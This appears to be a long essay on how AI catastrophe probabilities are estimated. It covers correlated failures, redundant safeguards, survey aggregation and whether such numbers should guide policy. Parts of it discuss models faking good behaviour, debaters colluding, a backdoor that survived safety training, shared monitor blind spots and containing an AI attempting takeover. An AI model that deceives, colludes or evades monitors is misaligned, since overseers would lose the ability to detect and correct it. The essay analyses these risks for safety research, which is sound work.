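Dung's limits hold only if the probabilities behind them are right. The moderate optimist gives each of the four stories a 50% chance and gets an upper limit of 6.25%. If each should have had 40%, all four fail together in 13% of futures. An unlisted story would then need a better than 50% chance of saving humanity in those futures to bring the risk below 6.25%. The lower limit can fail in the same way. If each of Carlsmith's six probabilities is a tenth higher than it should be, the correct product is 2.9% instead of 5.1%. His figure is then a lower limit only if the paths he left out add at least 2.2 percentage points.

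Even with perfect inputs, the upper limit can be too low if a survival story comes true and AI leads to catastrophe anyway. Cappelen and colleagues give an example in their replies. The United States and China might fight a nuclear war because of their race to build AI, without either ever building an extremely powerful system. The four-story calculation counts that future as a plateau, and so as survival. If 1% of the futures in which a survival story comes true end in a disaster like this, the moderate optimist's figure rises from 6.25% to 7.2%, and the strong optimist's from 0.01% to about 1%. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people could count such disasters separately. The result would then be an upper limit only on the danger from powerful AI systems, and people worried about AI in general may also be worried about the war.

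Dung's test for conflicts also requires both limits to refer to the same outcome. Carlsmith's 5% lower limit is far above the strong optimist's 0.01%. The difference in dates can't explain this, because the optimist's estimate covers a longer period and should therefore be higher. Different definitions of the outcome might explain it, since both numbers could be correct if nearly all of Carlsmith's catastrophes were worlds in which AI systems rule but leave people fairly free. Few people would expect that, so the conflict is a good reason to doubt at least one of the estimates.

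Using the least favourable probabilities one considers reasonable gives more dependable limits. The hesitant pessimist's lowest chances for the four stories give an upper limit of 81%, and Carlsmith's low probabilities for his six premises give a lower limit of about 1%. Leaving aside the differences in outcome and date, a person who accepted both would conclude that the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 81%. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not base decisions on such estimates. A government can't tell from a range this wide whether the risk is closer to 5% or 50%. But if the lower limit of 1% could be trusted, it would justify considerable spending on safety by itself, so it would be worth checking how well supported Carlsmith's lowest numbers are.

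## When the parts share a cause

Ten difficulties that each have a 10% chance of being fatal can give a total chance anywhere from 10% to 100%, depending on how they are related, which people usually know something about. For example, if researchers found a simple way to align AI systems, most of the technical hurdles on Soares's list would become easier at once. A single fact that raises or lowers the chance of several failures is called a common cause, and allowing for one can change an estimate more than carefully adjusting the separate parts.

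### An easy world and a hard world

Suppose an effort to make AI safe needs ten conditions to hold, and each has a 90% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is about 35%.

Now suppose that the effort could be taking place in either of two kinds of world. There is an 80% chance that the world is easy, in which case each condition holds 99% of the time. There is a 20% chance that it is hard, in which case each holds only 54% of the time. Someone asked about any one condition would still say 90%, because 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.9. But if the conditions are independent within each world, the chance that all ten hold is now:

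0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.54¹⁰ = 0.72

On average, one of the ten conditions fails either way. With two kinds of world, though, the failures are concentrated in the hard one, which averages 4.6, while the easy one averages 0.1. One failure is enough to ruin the effort, so the other three or four in the hard world do no further damage.

The chain rule also gives 72%, because each condition that holds makes the next one more likely. If the first condition holds, the chance that the world is easy rises from 80% to 88%, and the second condition's chance rises to 93.6%. If the conditions keep holding, the third's chance is 95.9% and the tenth's is 99%. Multiplying ten 90% figures leaves out these updates. In this example, a failure changes the estimates much more than a success does. If the first condition fails, the chance that the world is hard jumps from 20% to 92%, and the second condition's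 chance drops to 58%.

Success in this example depends almost entirely on whether the world is easy. If the chance of an easy world were 60% instead of 80%, the chance that all ten conditions hold would fall from 72% to 54%. People who disagree about the total would therefore do better to argue about whether the world is easy than about each condition separately.

A common cause could also make a large difference to a list like Soares's. Sixteen independent hurdles, each with an 87% chance of being cleared, give an 11% chance of clearing them all. But the hurdles might all depend on whether the world is easy or hard. If there is a 70% chance that it is easy, with each hurdle 99% likely to be cleared, and a 30% chance that it is hard, with each 59% likely, the average for each hurdle is still 87%, but the chance of clearing all sixteen is 60%. Soares could reply that he is fairly sure the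 world is hard. For someone certain of that, the common cause doesn't raise the chance of clearing all sixteen, which is about 0.02%.

### Safeguards that fail together

The same dependence raises the risk when the parts are backups for one another. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a one in ten billion chance of disaster if they are independent, and a 10% chance if they always fail together.

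The easy and hard worlds give results between these extremes. Suppose each safeguard fails 1% of the time in the easy world and 46% of the time in the hard one, which again averages 10%.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with an easy and a hard world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.008% |

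If the safeguards are independent, each one added removes nine-tenths of the remaining danger. In the model with two kinds of world, nearly all the danger left after the first few safeguards is in the hard world, where each further safeguard removes only about half of it.

A common cause tends to raise the chance of survival when survival needs everything on a list to go right, and to lower it when any one route would be enough. Any one of the four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues would be enough. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance of an easy world, where each story has an 80% chance, and a hard one, where each has 20%. They would give each story 50% when considering it separately, but all four fail in 21% of futures, not the 6.25% expected if the stories were independent. Cappelen and colleagues ask for each story's chance supposing that the earlier ones have failed,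 so this person should answer 50%, 32%, 24% and 21%. Their moderate optimist answers 50% every time, which is consistent only for someone who learns nothing about the later stories from the failure of the earlier ones, or who would have given the later stories better odds to begin with.

### How engineers count common causes

Reactor and spacecraft engineers have dealt with this problem for about fifty years. They call it common-cause failure, meaning that two or more similar components fail during the same mission for the same reason. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a set of NASA training slides by Siriwardana, gives the example of two valves on redundant lines. The valves have a similar design and manufacturer, do the same work and sit in the same environment, so they are considerably more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

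If one component's breakdown directly disables another, analysts can draw that connection in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a given disaster. They use common-cause estimates for connections the diagram leaves out, such as two pumps sharing a maintenance crew or a faulty instruction manual.

The simplest method is the beta factor, which Stott, Britton and colleagues, in *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, trace to work by Fleming in 1975. Beta, written β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables all its duplicates. If each component fails with probability Q, the chance that all n of them fail is approximately:

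P(all n fail) ≈ ((1 − β) × Q)ⁿ + β × Q

Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, reports that typically a tenth of failures have a common cause. Suppose β is 0.1 and a component fails once in a thousand missions, so Q is 0.001. For two components, the formula puts the chance that both fail at 0.0009² + 0.0001, or about 1 in 9,900. If their failures were independent, it would be one in a million. A third component lowers the risk only to about 1 in 10,000, and adding more can't lower it below that, because the common cause alone disables all of them that often.

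If the same β applied to ten AI safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, the chance of disaster would be 1%, far higher than the 0.008% in the table above. Both calculations allow for a common cause, but the formula assumes that a shared failure defeats every safeguard, whereas in the hard world each safeguard still works slightly more than half the time. The formula is a better fit for a flaw that blinds every monitoring program, and the hard world is more like a generally difficult problem that some methods might still solve.

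Engineers can also allow for causes that disable some duplicates but not others. *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?* (Harden, 2017) considers a spacecraft with up to eight communication lines, any one of which is enough. Each line has an invented failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Harden uses alpha factors, which give the share of failures that disable a particular number of components. With two lines, about 6.9% of failures disable both, and the chance of losing both is 1 in 14,300. With eight lines, about 0.4% of failures disable all eight, and the chance of losing them all is 1 in 233,200.

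Harden concludes that lines beyond the fourth add little, since each removes less than 1% of the danger of relying on a single line. This is a reasonable way to decide whether another cable is worth the added weight. But the remaining risk with four lines is 1 in 39,700, and going to eight cuts it almost sixfold. When the risk is human extinction, that reduction could matter a great deal.

The hardest part is finding the right factors. Reactor analysts now mostly use alpha factors or a similar method with several parameters (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, 2026), which they estimate from records of failures at nuclear plants. Spacecraft analysts have too few launches to do the same, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center borrows the reactor figures because it has nothing more suitable (Hark, Britton and colleagues, *Common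 Cause Failure Modeling*). Even for reactors, as Stott and colleagues point out, somebody has to judge which failures shared a cause, and the estimates also depend on whether plants test their components all at once or one at a time. AI companies have no comparable records, so any β for their safeguards is a guess.

Engineers can still say what kind of backup is likely to help. Jones (2016) defines a common-cause failure in practical terms as one that identical spares can't cure, and suggests that life-support systems on a trip to Mars would probably have some. Failures on the International Space Station suggest the same, and fixing them would probably take design changes. A second copy of an AI monitor is also an identical spare, so if the monitor misses a certain kind of deception because of how its developers trained it, the copy will miss it too. Jones recommends components that use different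 technologies, come from different manufacturers and don't share control or power. For AI, that might mean monitors from separate companies, trained on different data, with logs that the monitored system can't alter.

### Likely common causes for AI

The difficulty of alignment probably affects more parts of an estimate than any other factor. If alignment is easy, safe systems will not be much harder to build than dangerous ones, so Carlsmith's third premise will be false, and the alignment survival story will probably come true. Soares's researchers will also have fewer lethal problems to foresee, and can make more mistakes about the rest. If alignment is hard, several of these parts will go badly together.

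Image generators are a hopeful comparison. A good picture needs plausible anatomy, lighting, perspective and composition, and the same training improved them all together. Multiplying a modest chance of success for each would have wrongly suggested that a machine would almost never get them all right. Alignment might turn out similarly, with one good method solving many problems that now look separate. The comparison is weaker on the number of attempts, because engineers could throw away years of bad pictures, and people may not get as many tries at alignment.

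Fast progress in AI capabilities can cause several difficulties at once. Researchers have less time to find safety methods that work, companies have less time to test them, and laws may be out of date before they take effect. Methods that use today's AI systems to supervise the next ones can also fail, since a large jump in capabilities would leave the supervisor too far behind.

Competent institutions can help at almost every stage. A well-run company is more likely to listen to warnings, guard its designs and pay for slower but safer methods. Competent governments can make other companies do the same, and can respond better if a dangerous system gets loose. A government that handles one of these tasks badly is therefore more likely to handle the others badly too.

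A common cause can make some routes to survival less likely and others more likely. If alignment is hard and early systems cause frightening accidents, a ban becomes more likely. Someone who assumes that every route becomes less likely will then overestimate the danger. The causes also interact, since a problem that competent people could solve in thirty years may be hopeless in three.

One way to allow for all this is to draw a probability tree whose first branches are kinds of world, such as those where alignment is easy and those where it is hard. This requires more judgements than a single chain, but each is easier because it takes the common cause as given. For example, it may be hard to say how likely governments are to contain a rogue AI in general, but easier if we assume that progress has been slow and alignment is nearly solved.

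### Whether alignment techniques share their weaknesses

AI companies increasingly rely on defence in depth, using several safeguards so that some can fail without disaster. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far this would help if the safeguards were alignment techniques. In what they describe as an exploratory analysis, Dung and Mai use theoretical arguments and published experiments to compare seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail.

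Three techniques that developers can add fairly easily to today's models have nearly the same weaknesses. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The second is a variant in which another AI system judges the model's answers according to written principles. The third is weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will learn to do better than its supervisor. Dung and Mai think all three may fail if capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly, or if models learn early in training to fake good behaviour. They may also fail if judging an answer is not much easier than producing it, or if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. None of the three clearly prevents emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many unrelated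 ways.

Two more ambitious techniques avoid most of these weaknesses but would require large sacrifices from developers. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. The other is iterated distillation and amplification, in which people repeatedly break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems and use the results to train a stronger one. Dung and Mai expect companies to resist both for fear of falling behind. The less demanding techniques therefore depend mainly on alignment being fairly easy, and the ambitious ones on institutions being willing to make the sacrifices. Having both kinds is useful because alignment could be hard even if institutions are competent. If alignment is hard and institutions are not competent, both kinds would probably fail.

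Dung and Mai consider debate with representation engineering the most promising combination. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them. Debate might expose a model faking good behaviour that representation engineering might miss. Debate requires that the debaters don't collude and that the judge can follow arguments far beyond human ability. Representation engineering requires neither, but both methods could fail if a model generalizes from its training in dangerous ways.

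But the two techniques protect each other only if their weaknesses don't appear together. If models learned early to fake good behaviour and also colluded, the faking could defeat representation engineering and the collusion could defeat debate. Suppose each problem has a 20% chance of occurring. Both would occur in 4% of futures if they were independent, and in as many as 20% if they had a common cause. A common cause is plausible, since a model that deceives its makers would have reason to help another model do the same.

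Dung and Mai also don't estimate how often techniques with the same weakness would fail together. They count a condition as a weakness if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, which could mean 5% or 95%. Two techniques that each fail 5% of the time under that condition might still back each other up well. They do cite some direct evidence of joint failure. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues studied a model with a backdoor, a hidden tendency to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in its instructions. Human feedback, training on good examples and training against adversarial attacks did not remove it, even in combination.

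Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a less reliable technique if its failures are less closely related to those of existing ones. Suppose a company has a safeguard that fails 10% of the time. It could add a second that fails 5% of the time, always when the first also fails, or one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first. Both safeguards would fail together 5% of the time with the more reliable addition, but only 3% of the time with the less reliable one.

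### Learning from the early premises

A common cause can be a fact about the world or a belief that affects many of a person's answers. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, uses this to explain why multiplying the probabilities of many stages tends to give too low a result, an error known as the multiple-stage fallacy. The post argues that people change their minds too little when they suppose that the earlier stages have happened. It considers this a larger error than leaving out other paths to the outcome, which is the explanation people often give. The author thinks the omitted paths matter fairly little for Carlsmith's chain, although many individually aligned systems could perhaps together cause people to lose control. The author is about 75% confident that the post is largely correct.

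For example, someone who expects technology to advance smoothly may doubt both Carlsmith's third premise, that alignment will be hard, and his fifth, that AI systems could disempower humanity. To estimate the fifth, they have to assume the third is true, but they can easily do that without reconsidering the belief in smooth progress that made it seem unlikely. Similarly, someone who believes that people usually resist bad incentives may give lower estimates for both the second premise, about incentives to build dangerous systems, and the fourth, about deploying them.

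The reviewers' answers to Carlsmith's report allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose a reader thinks that either Kokotajlo or Aschenbrenner has the right picture of AI risk, and gives each a 50% chance. She could average their two probabilities for each premise and multiply the averages. But each premise that comes true is evidence for the reviewer who thought it more likely, who here is always Kokotajlo. In the last column, she takes this into account.

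| Premise | Simple average | Average if she learns from earlier premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 51% | 51% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 85% | 88% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 58% | 67% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 78% | 87% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 58% | 87% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 74% | 97% |
| Product | 8% | 22% |

The 22% is also the average of the two reviewers' own products, 44% and 0.5%. By the fifth premise, her trust in Kokotajlo's view has risen from 50% to 90%. The gap between the columns would be smaller if the two reviewers disagreed less.

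This calculation assumes each reviewer's views are either all right or all wrong, which may be too strict. A reviewer could be wrong about how soon APS systems will arrive because they misjudged the growth of computing power, and still be right about how people would respond to an accident. The reader should then learn less about the fifth premise from the first than the calculation implies. The reader could still learn a lot about the fifth from the fourth, because both concern how well people handle misbehaving systems.

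*Multiple stages of fallacy* checks whether the reviewers' answers go together by converting their probabilities to log odds and calculating the correlation between answers for each pair of premises. Most of the correlations are positive, so reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to do the same for others. The paper says this deserves almost no trust as evidence and offers it mainly as an illustration. There were only about a dozen reviewers, the paper leaves one out, and Soares's three numbers had to stand in for six. The correlations are also not independent of each other, which rules out a simple test of whether so many positive ones could be chance. Thorstad is an exception to the pattern, since he gave very low probabilities to two premises and high ones to the first and last.

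If the correlation were strong, a few underlying beliefs would probably account for much of the disagreement, so evidence about one premise should often change a person's view of others. Even a strong correlation would not prove that any reviewer had made a mistake, because someone with good reason to think the world is hard should give high probabilities to several premises.

People can also learn from being wrong without finding out why. The post compares this to a trader who bets against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on three successive days and loses each time. On the fourth day, the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, despite knowing nothing new about Boeing. Similarly, someone who doubted Carlsmith's first three premises and saw them all come true would have reason to trust the people who had expected them, even if they still had no idea why his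 fourth premise should be true.

The author supports this with a result about logical inductors, which are mathematical models of an ideal reasoner that gives probabilities to logical statements and improves them over time. Suppose a simple process, meaning one that a computer can run reasonably quickly, produces an endless series of statements S1, S2, S3 and so on. As long as they don't contradict what the reasoner takes for granted, then as n grows:

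P(Sn | S1 and S2 and … and Sn−1) → 1

The reasoner becomes almost certain of the next statement if it supposes that all the earlier ones are true, even if it found each one unlikely on its own. Supposing that the statements are true is like adding them to the reasoner's axioms, and a logical inductor eventually learns to trust any simple process that produces only statements its axioms can prove. This holds even when none of the statements logically implies another.

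The result describes the long run, and Carlsmith's chain has only six premises. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin's civilizations illustrate the effect in a short series. They had a 3% chance of surviving five threats with separately unknown survival rates. If all five threats shared one unknown rate, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely, surviving each threat would be evidence that the rate is high. The chance of surviving the next one would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, and the chance of surviving all five would be 1/6, or 17%. For six premises, the same reasoning gives 14% instead of 1.6%. But premises about chips, corporate incentives and the value of a future without human control have much less in common than repeated trials of a single process, so an estimate for them should rise less.

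## When the inputs are themselves uncertain

Few people who give a premise a 40% chance would insist on exactly 40%. They might think anything from 10% to 70% is reasonable. With Carlsmith's own low and high probabilities, the product ranges from about 1% to about 40%. Using a range for each premise doesn't necessarily change the overall chance of catastrophe, though ranges can change the answer in some calculations. The best-known example comes from the search for alien life.

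### An empty galaxy

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why people see no sign of aliens, given how many stars there are. Astronomers often estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets that develop life. Most users enter a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this hides a large chance that the galaxy contains no other civilizations.

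Sandberg and colleagues give a simplified example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilization. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilizations on average, and the chance of none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when they repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

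The average is still 100 civilizations, but the median is only about 9, because some draws give thousands while many give very few. With ranges based on their reading of the science, the Drake equation gives a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. Most of the uncertainty comes from how easily life begins, which they think could vary by a factor of at least 10²⁰⁰.

Ranges matter when estimating the chance of an empty galaxy because that chance depends on more than the average number of civilizations. If a coin toss decides whether there are 200 civilizations or none, the average is 100, but the galaxy is empty half the time. Carlsmith's product, by contrast, is already the chance of the event he cares about. If a coin toss decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 20% or zero, the overall risk is 10%.

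### Forty-two sets of answers

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) applied the same method to Carlsmith's model. Bates, a health economist who also writes as Froolow, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The six survey questions were based on Carlsmith's premises, but they asked about the risk once artificial general intelligence exists, dropped the 2070 deadline and separated deliberate misuse from loss of control.

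A computer then picked one person's answer to each of the six questions at random and multiplied the answers together, so a single run could combine the views of six different people. About 51% of the 5,000 runs gave a risk below 3%, so the median was just under 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, though a few possible worlds are extremely dangerous.

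The results lean towards low numbers because one low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would not raise that. When Bates instead took Carlsmith's own numbers and varied each by at most 1%, the results stayed close to Carlsmith's original product.

Bates's headline figure is 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the average answers. The two figures differ in where they use averages as well as in whether they allow for uncertainty, so the more than tenfold gap can't be attributed to uncertainty alone. For both, Bates took the geometric mean of the odds and converted the result back into a probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. The table adds the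 ordinary mean, which came up when readers discussed the essay.

| Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the odds for each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Ordinary mean for each question, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Ordinary mean of the 5,000 runs | 9.7% |
| Median of the 5,000 runs | just under 3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds in the 5,000 runs | 1.6% |

Only the step from the second row to the third replaces single numbers with ranges, and it does not change the risk. The rest of the fall comes from changing the type of average. The geometric mean of the odds gives extra weight to numbers near 0 or 100%. The typical answer to each question was above 50%, so people who were nearly certain raised the average for that question, but most of the products were small, so the average of the products was lowered by those near zero.

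### Two factors and three averages

The same thing happens with only two factors. Suppose that AI causes a catastrophe only if it escapes its makers' control and nobody then manages to stop it. Someone thinks the chance of each is either 10% or 90%, finds both values equally likely, and sees no connection between the two. There are four equally likely cases:

| Chance that AI escapes | Chance that nobody stops it | Chance of catastrophe |
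|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The mean risk is 25%, which is what this person would get by multiplying 50% by 50%. The median is 9%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 12.5%.

A decision that depends on the chance of catastrophe should use the mean. Out of 400 futures, 100 for each row of the table, catastrophe happens in 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100, or a quarter. Suppose a treaty would remove the danger completely and would be worth signing if the risk were above 15%. Someone using the mean would rightly sign it, but someone using either of the other averages would not.

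Ranges do change the mean when the factors vary together. The general rule is:

mean of A × B = (mean of A × mean of B) + covariance of A and B

Covariance measures how much the two factors tend to be high or low together, and it is zero if they are independent. If escape and failure to stop the AI are either both 10% likely or both 90% likely, the covariance is 0.16 and the mean risk rises to 41%. If one is always 10% when the other is 90%, the covariance is −0.16 and the mean risk is 9%.

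The chain rule gives the same 41% without any ranges, as long as the person correctly estimates the chance that nobody stops the AI given that it has escaped. That chance is 82%, because a world where AI has escaped is probably the more dangerous one, and 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. The same effect appeared in the example of an easy and a hard world.

Bates's simulation removes any such connection, because it draws each answer separately. Kokotajlo's and Aschenbrenner's estimates for Carlsmith's premises give an average risk of 8% if their answers are mixed this way, but 22% if each person's answers stay together. Bates acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to correlated inputs. The true mean for the 42 respondents could therefore be well above 9.7% if people who were pessimistic about one question had good reason to be pessimistic about the others.

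### Objections to the geometric mean

Many of the essay's critics accepted that distributions are worth studying but rejected the 1.6%. One gave an example in which a fair coin decides whether a second coin lands heads 99% or 1% of the time. The chance of heads on the second coin is 50%, but the geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9%, and the same calculation gives 9.9% for tails. Bates had used the geometric mean of the odds, which does give 50% here, but this method solves the problem only when the cases are symmetrical. In the treaty example, it halves the risk.

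Bates's own results also rule out 1.6% as the overall risk. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points. A single answer of 0% can also reduce a geometric mean to zero, so Bates changed answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%. Removing outlying answers, as a reader suggested, raised the headline figure from 1.6% to about 7%.

A defender of the method replied that the geometric mean of the odds has performed best for combining several people's forecasts of complex events. That may be a good reason to use it on 42 people's overall estimates, but it is a much weaker reason to use it on 5,000 products, most of which nobody in the survey believed.

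The claim that most worlds are low-risk also depends on whether the model treats catastrophe or survival as the outcome that requires several things to happen. Suppose survival requires two things, each with a chance of either 10% or 90%. The median chance of survival is then 9%, so catastrophe looks very likely in most worlds, although the mean chance of survival is 25%. Bates's headline was optimistic, but a survey based on Soares's list could have produced an equally pessimistic one.

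Open Philanthropy gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in a 2023 contest, though its judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Which facts are worth learning

Many different mixes of possible worlds average out to a 10% risk. Half the worlds could have a 1% risk and half a 19% risk, or nine-tenths could have a 0.1% risk and the rest 99.1%. Dividing the risk this way is useful only if somebody can find out which kind of world they are in and would then act differently.

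Bates explained this with a house that may have faulty wiring. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a bad electrician called Smith wired it, in which case the house has a 50% chance of catching fire while the owner lives there. Otherwise the chance is 1%. A fire would cost $100,000, and rewiring costs $15,000 and lowers the chance of fire to 1%. Without knowing who did the wiring, the owner does best to leave it alone, at an expected cost of $10,800. An owner who could find out would rewire only if it was Smith, and the expected cost would fall to $4,000. Finding out is therefore worth up to $6,800. If Smith's houses had only a 12% chance of fire, the owner would do best to leave the wiring alone whoever did it, so finding out would be worth nothing.

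For AI, Bates thinks the most useful thing to learn is whether people could contain a system that was trying to take over. In the simulation, most runs in which containment was at least about 60% likely were low-risk. The self-described experts differed most from the whole group on containment, putting the chance that it fails at 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents. The superforecasters and Carlsmith also disagreed most on this question of recovery.

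However, a survey can only show where people disagree, and some of the things they disagree about may depend on what people do. Someone might give alignment a 75% chance of being hopeless because careless companies will probably be able to build powerful AI. Governments could lower that chance by controlling who can build it, but no law will help if alignment is hopeless for mathematical reasons.

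New evidence about the outcome should mostly change our estimates of the factors that were least certain. Sandberg and colleagues found that the absence of visible aliens lowers the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of 7 to 10³⁷, depending on how easy aliens would be to detect, but lowers the estimate of how long civilizations last by at most a factor of two. Similarly, if powerful AI had existed for twenty years without a catastrophe, someone who had been sure about incentives but unsure about alignment should mainly revise their view of alignment.

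### If the argument itself is wrong

Putting ranges on Carlsmith's premises still assumes that his chain describes the danger correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk supposing that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

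Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and there is only a one in a thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. The survival stories paper was also published with wrong figures.

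An argument can fail because its background theory is inadequate, its model leaves out something important, or somebody miscalculated. If the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, the model has a 90% chance of being adequate given that the theory is, and the calculation has a 99% chance of being correct, the argument has about an 80% chance of being sound. The table applies this to four estimates based on Carlsmith's argument. It assumes that if the argument is flawed, the risk is 10%, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers.

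| | Risk if the argument is sound | Risk with a 20% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| Soares | 77% | 64% |

Doubt about the argument hardly changes Carlsmith's estimate, but it makes Thorstad's a hundred thousand times higher. Thorstad's estimate then depends almost entirely on how likely he would think catastrophe was if the argument failed, which he can't work out from the argument itself. Soares's very high estimate falls, because doubt makes extreme estimates in either direction more moderate.

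A second argument reduces the problem if it is independent of the first. If each has a 20% chance of being flawed, there is only a 4% chance that both are. But most arguments about AI catastrophe share assumptions, for example that training may give systems goals nobody intended, so a mistake in one is likely to appear in others.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go much further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They regard these probabilities as speculation that seems more rigorous because it is stated as a number. Hickman (2024) reports in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that they oppose basing policy on forecasts of rare, unique or distant events unless the system is purely physical. Astronomers can use the laws of gravity to estimate whether an asteroid will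 hit the Earth, but there are no comparable laws for how companies, governments and AI systems behave.

The variation in these estimates gives Narayanan and Kapoor considerable support. Carlsmith's reviewers read the same report, yet their estimates differed by a factor of almost four million. Bates got either 18.7% or 1.6% from the same 42 sets of answers. An official who wanted to justify a policy could easily find an estimate to support it.

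Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that stating beliefs as probabilities makes people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress. She also sees forecasts as a supplement to other tools, such as scenario planning. But a good record on the early steps of a decomposition is only weak evidence that someone can judge whether humanity would recover from losing control.

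The podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (Doom Debates, 2024) calls the essay a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, which treats a probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes something. On that view, anyone can assign a probability to an event that has never happened. This answers the claim that such probabilities are meaningless, but an official could accept that answer and still ask why a stranger's strength of belief should decide a law.

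Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or that, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, they would make things worse. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* asks people who dismiss the danger whether they think the risk is negligible, or think it is substantial but should be ignored anyway. Anyone who thinks the risk is negligible has already made a rough estimate.

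Many decisions don't need a precise estimate of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help across a range of estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. Bates thinks most safety work that was worth funding before the essay would still be worth funding at a risk of 1.6%. If a research programme is worth funding whenever the risk is above 0.1%, people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both vote for it. But if a thirty-year ban on advanced AI is justified only when the risk is above 20%, a government would have to decide whose estimate to trust. If it refused to choose, there would be no ban, just as if it had accepted the lower estimate.

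## What experiments show about judging a whole from its parts

There is no record of past AI catastrophes against which to check an estimate. But psychologists have tested how people judge simpler events made of several parts, such as lucky draws and cars that won't start. Their results suggest which mistakes to expect when people estimate the chance of AI catastrophe from a list of its parts.

### Seven draws in a row

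In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between a gamble on a single draw and a gamble on a series of draws. If each of seven draws has a 90% chance of succeeding, all seven succeed 48% of the time, but people preferred betting on all seven to betting on a single draw with a 50% chance. If each of the seven has a 10% chance, at least one succeeds 52% of the time, but people preferred the single 50% draw.

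In both cases, people's estimates for the series stayed too close to the probability of one draw. They seem to have started from that probability and adjusted too little, down from 90% in one case and up from 10% in the other.

If a safety effort faces seven difficulties that each have a 10% chance of being fatal, it has a 48% chance of getting past them all. Someone who judges the effort without multiplying will probably think it more likely to succeed than fail. Failing to multiply also makes catastrophe seem too likely to someone who thinks of it as a chain of steps. Carlsmith gave his six premises between 40% and 95% each, and a reader who finds them all fairly plausible may be surprised that they multiply to 5%. Multiplying corrects the error in both cases if the separate probabilities are right.

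The bets show the direction of the error but not its size. Someone who prefers a 48% gamble to a 50% one may be overestimating the 48% gamble by only a little more than two percentage points. The draws were also much simpler than Carlsmith's premises, since nobody had to work out how success on one draw affected the chance of success on the next.

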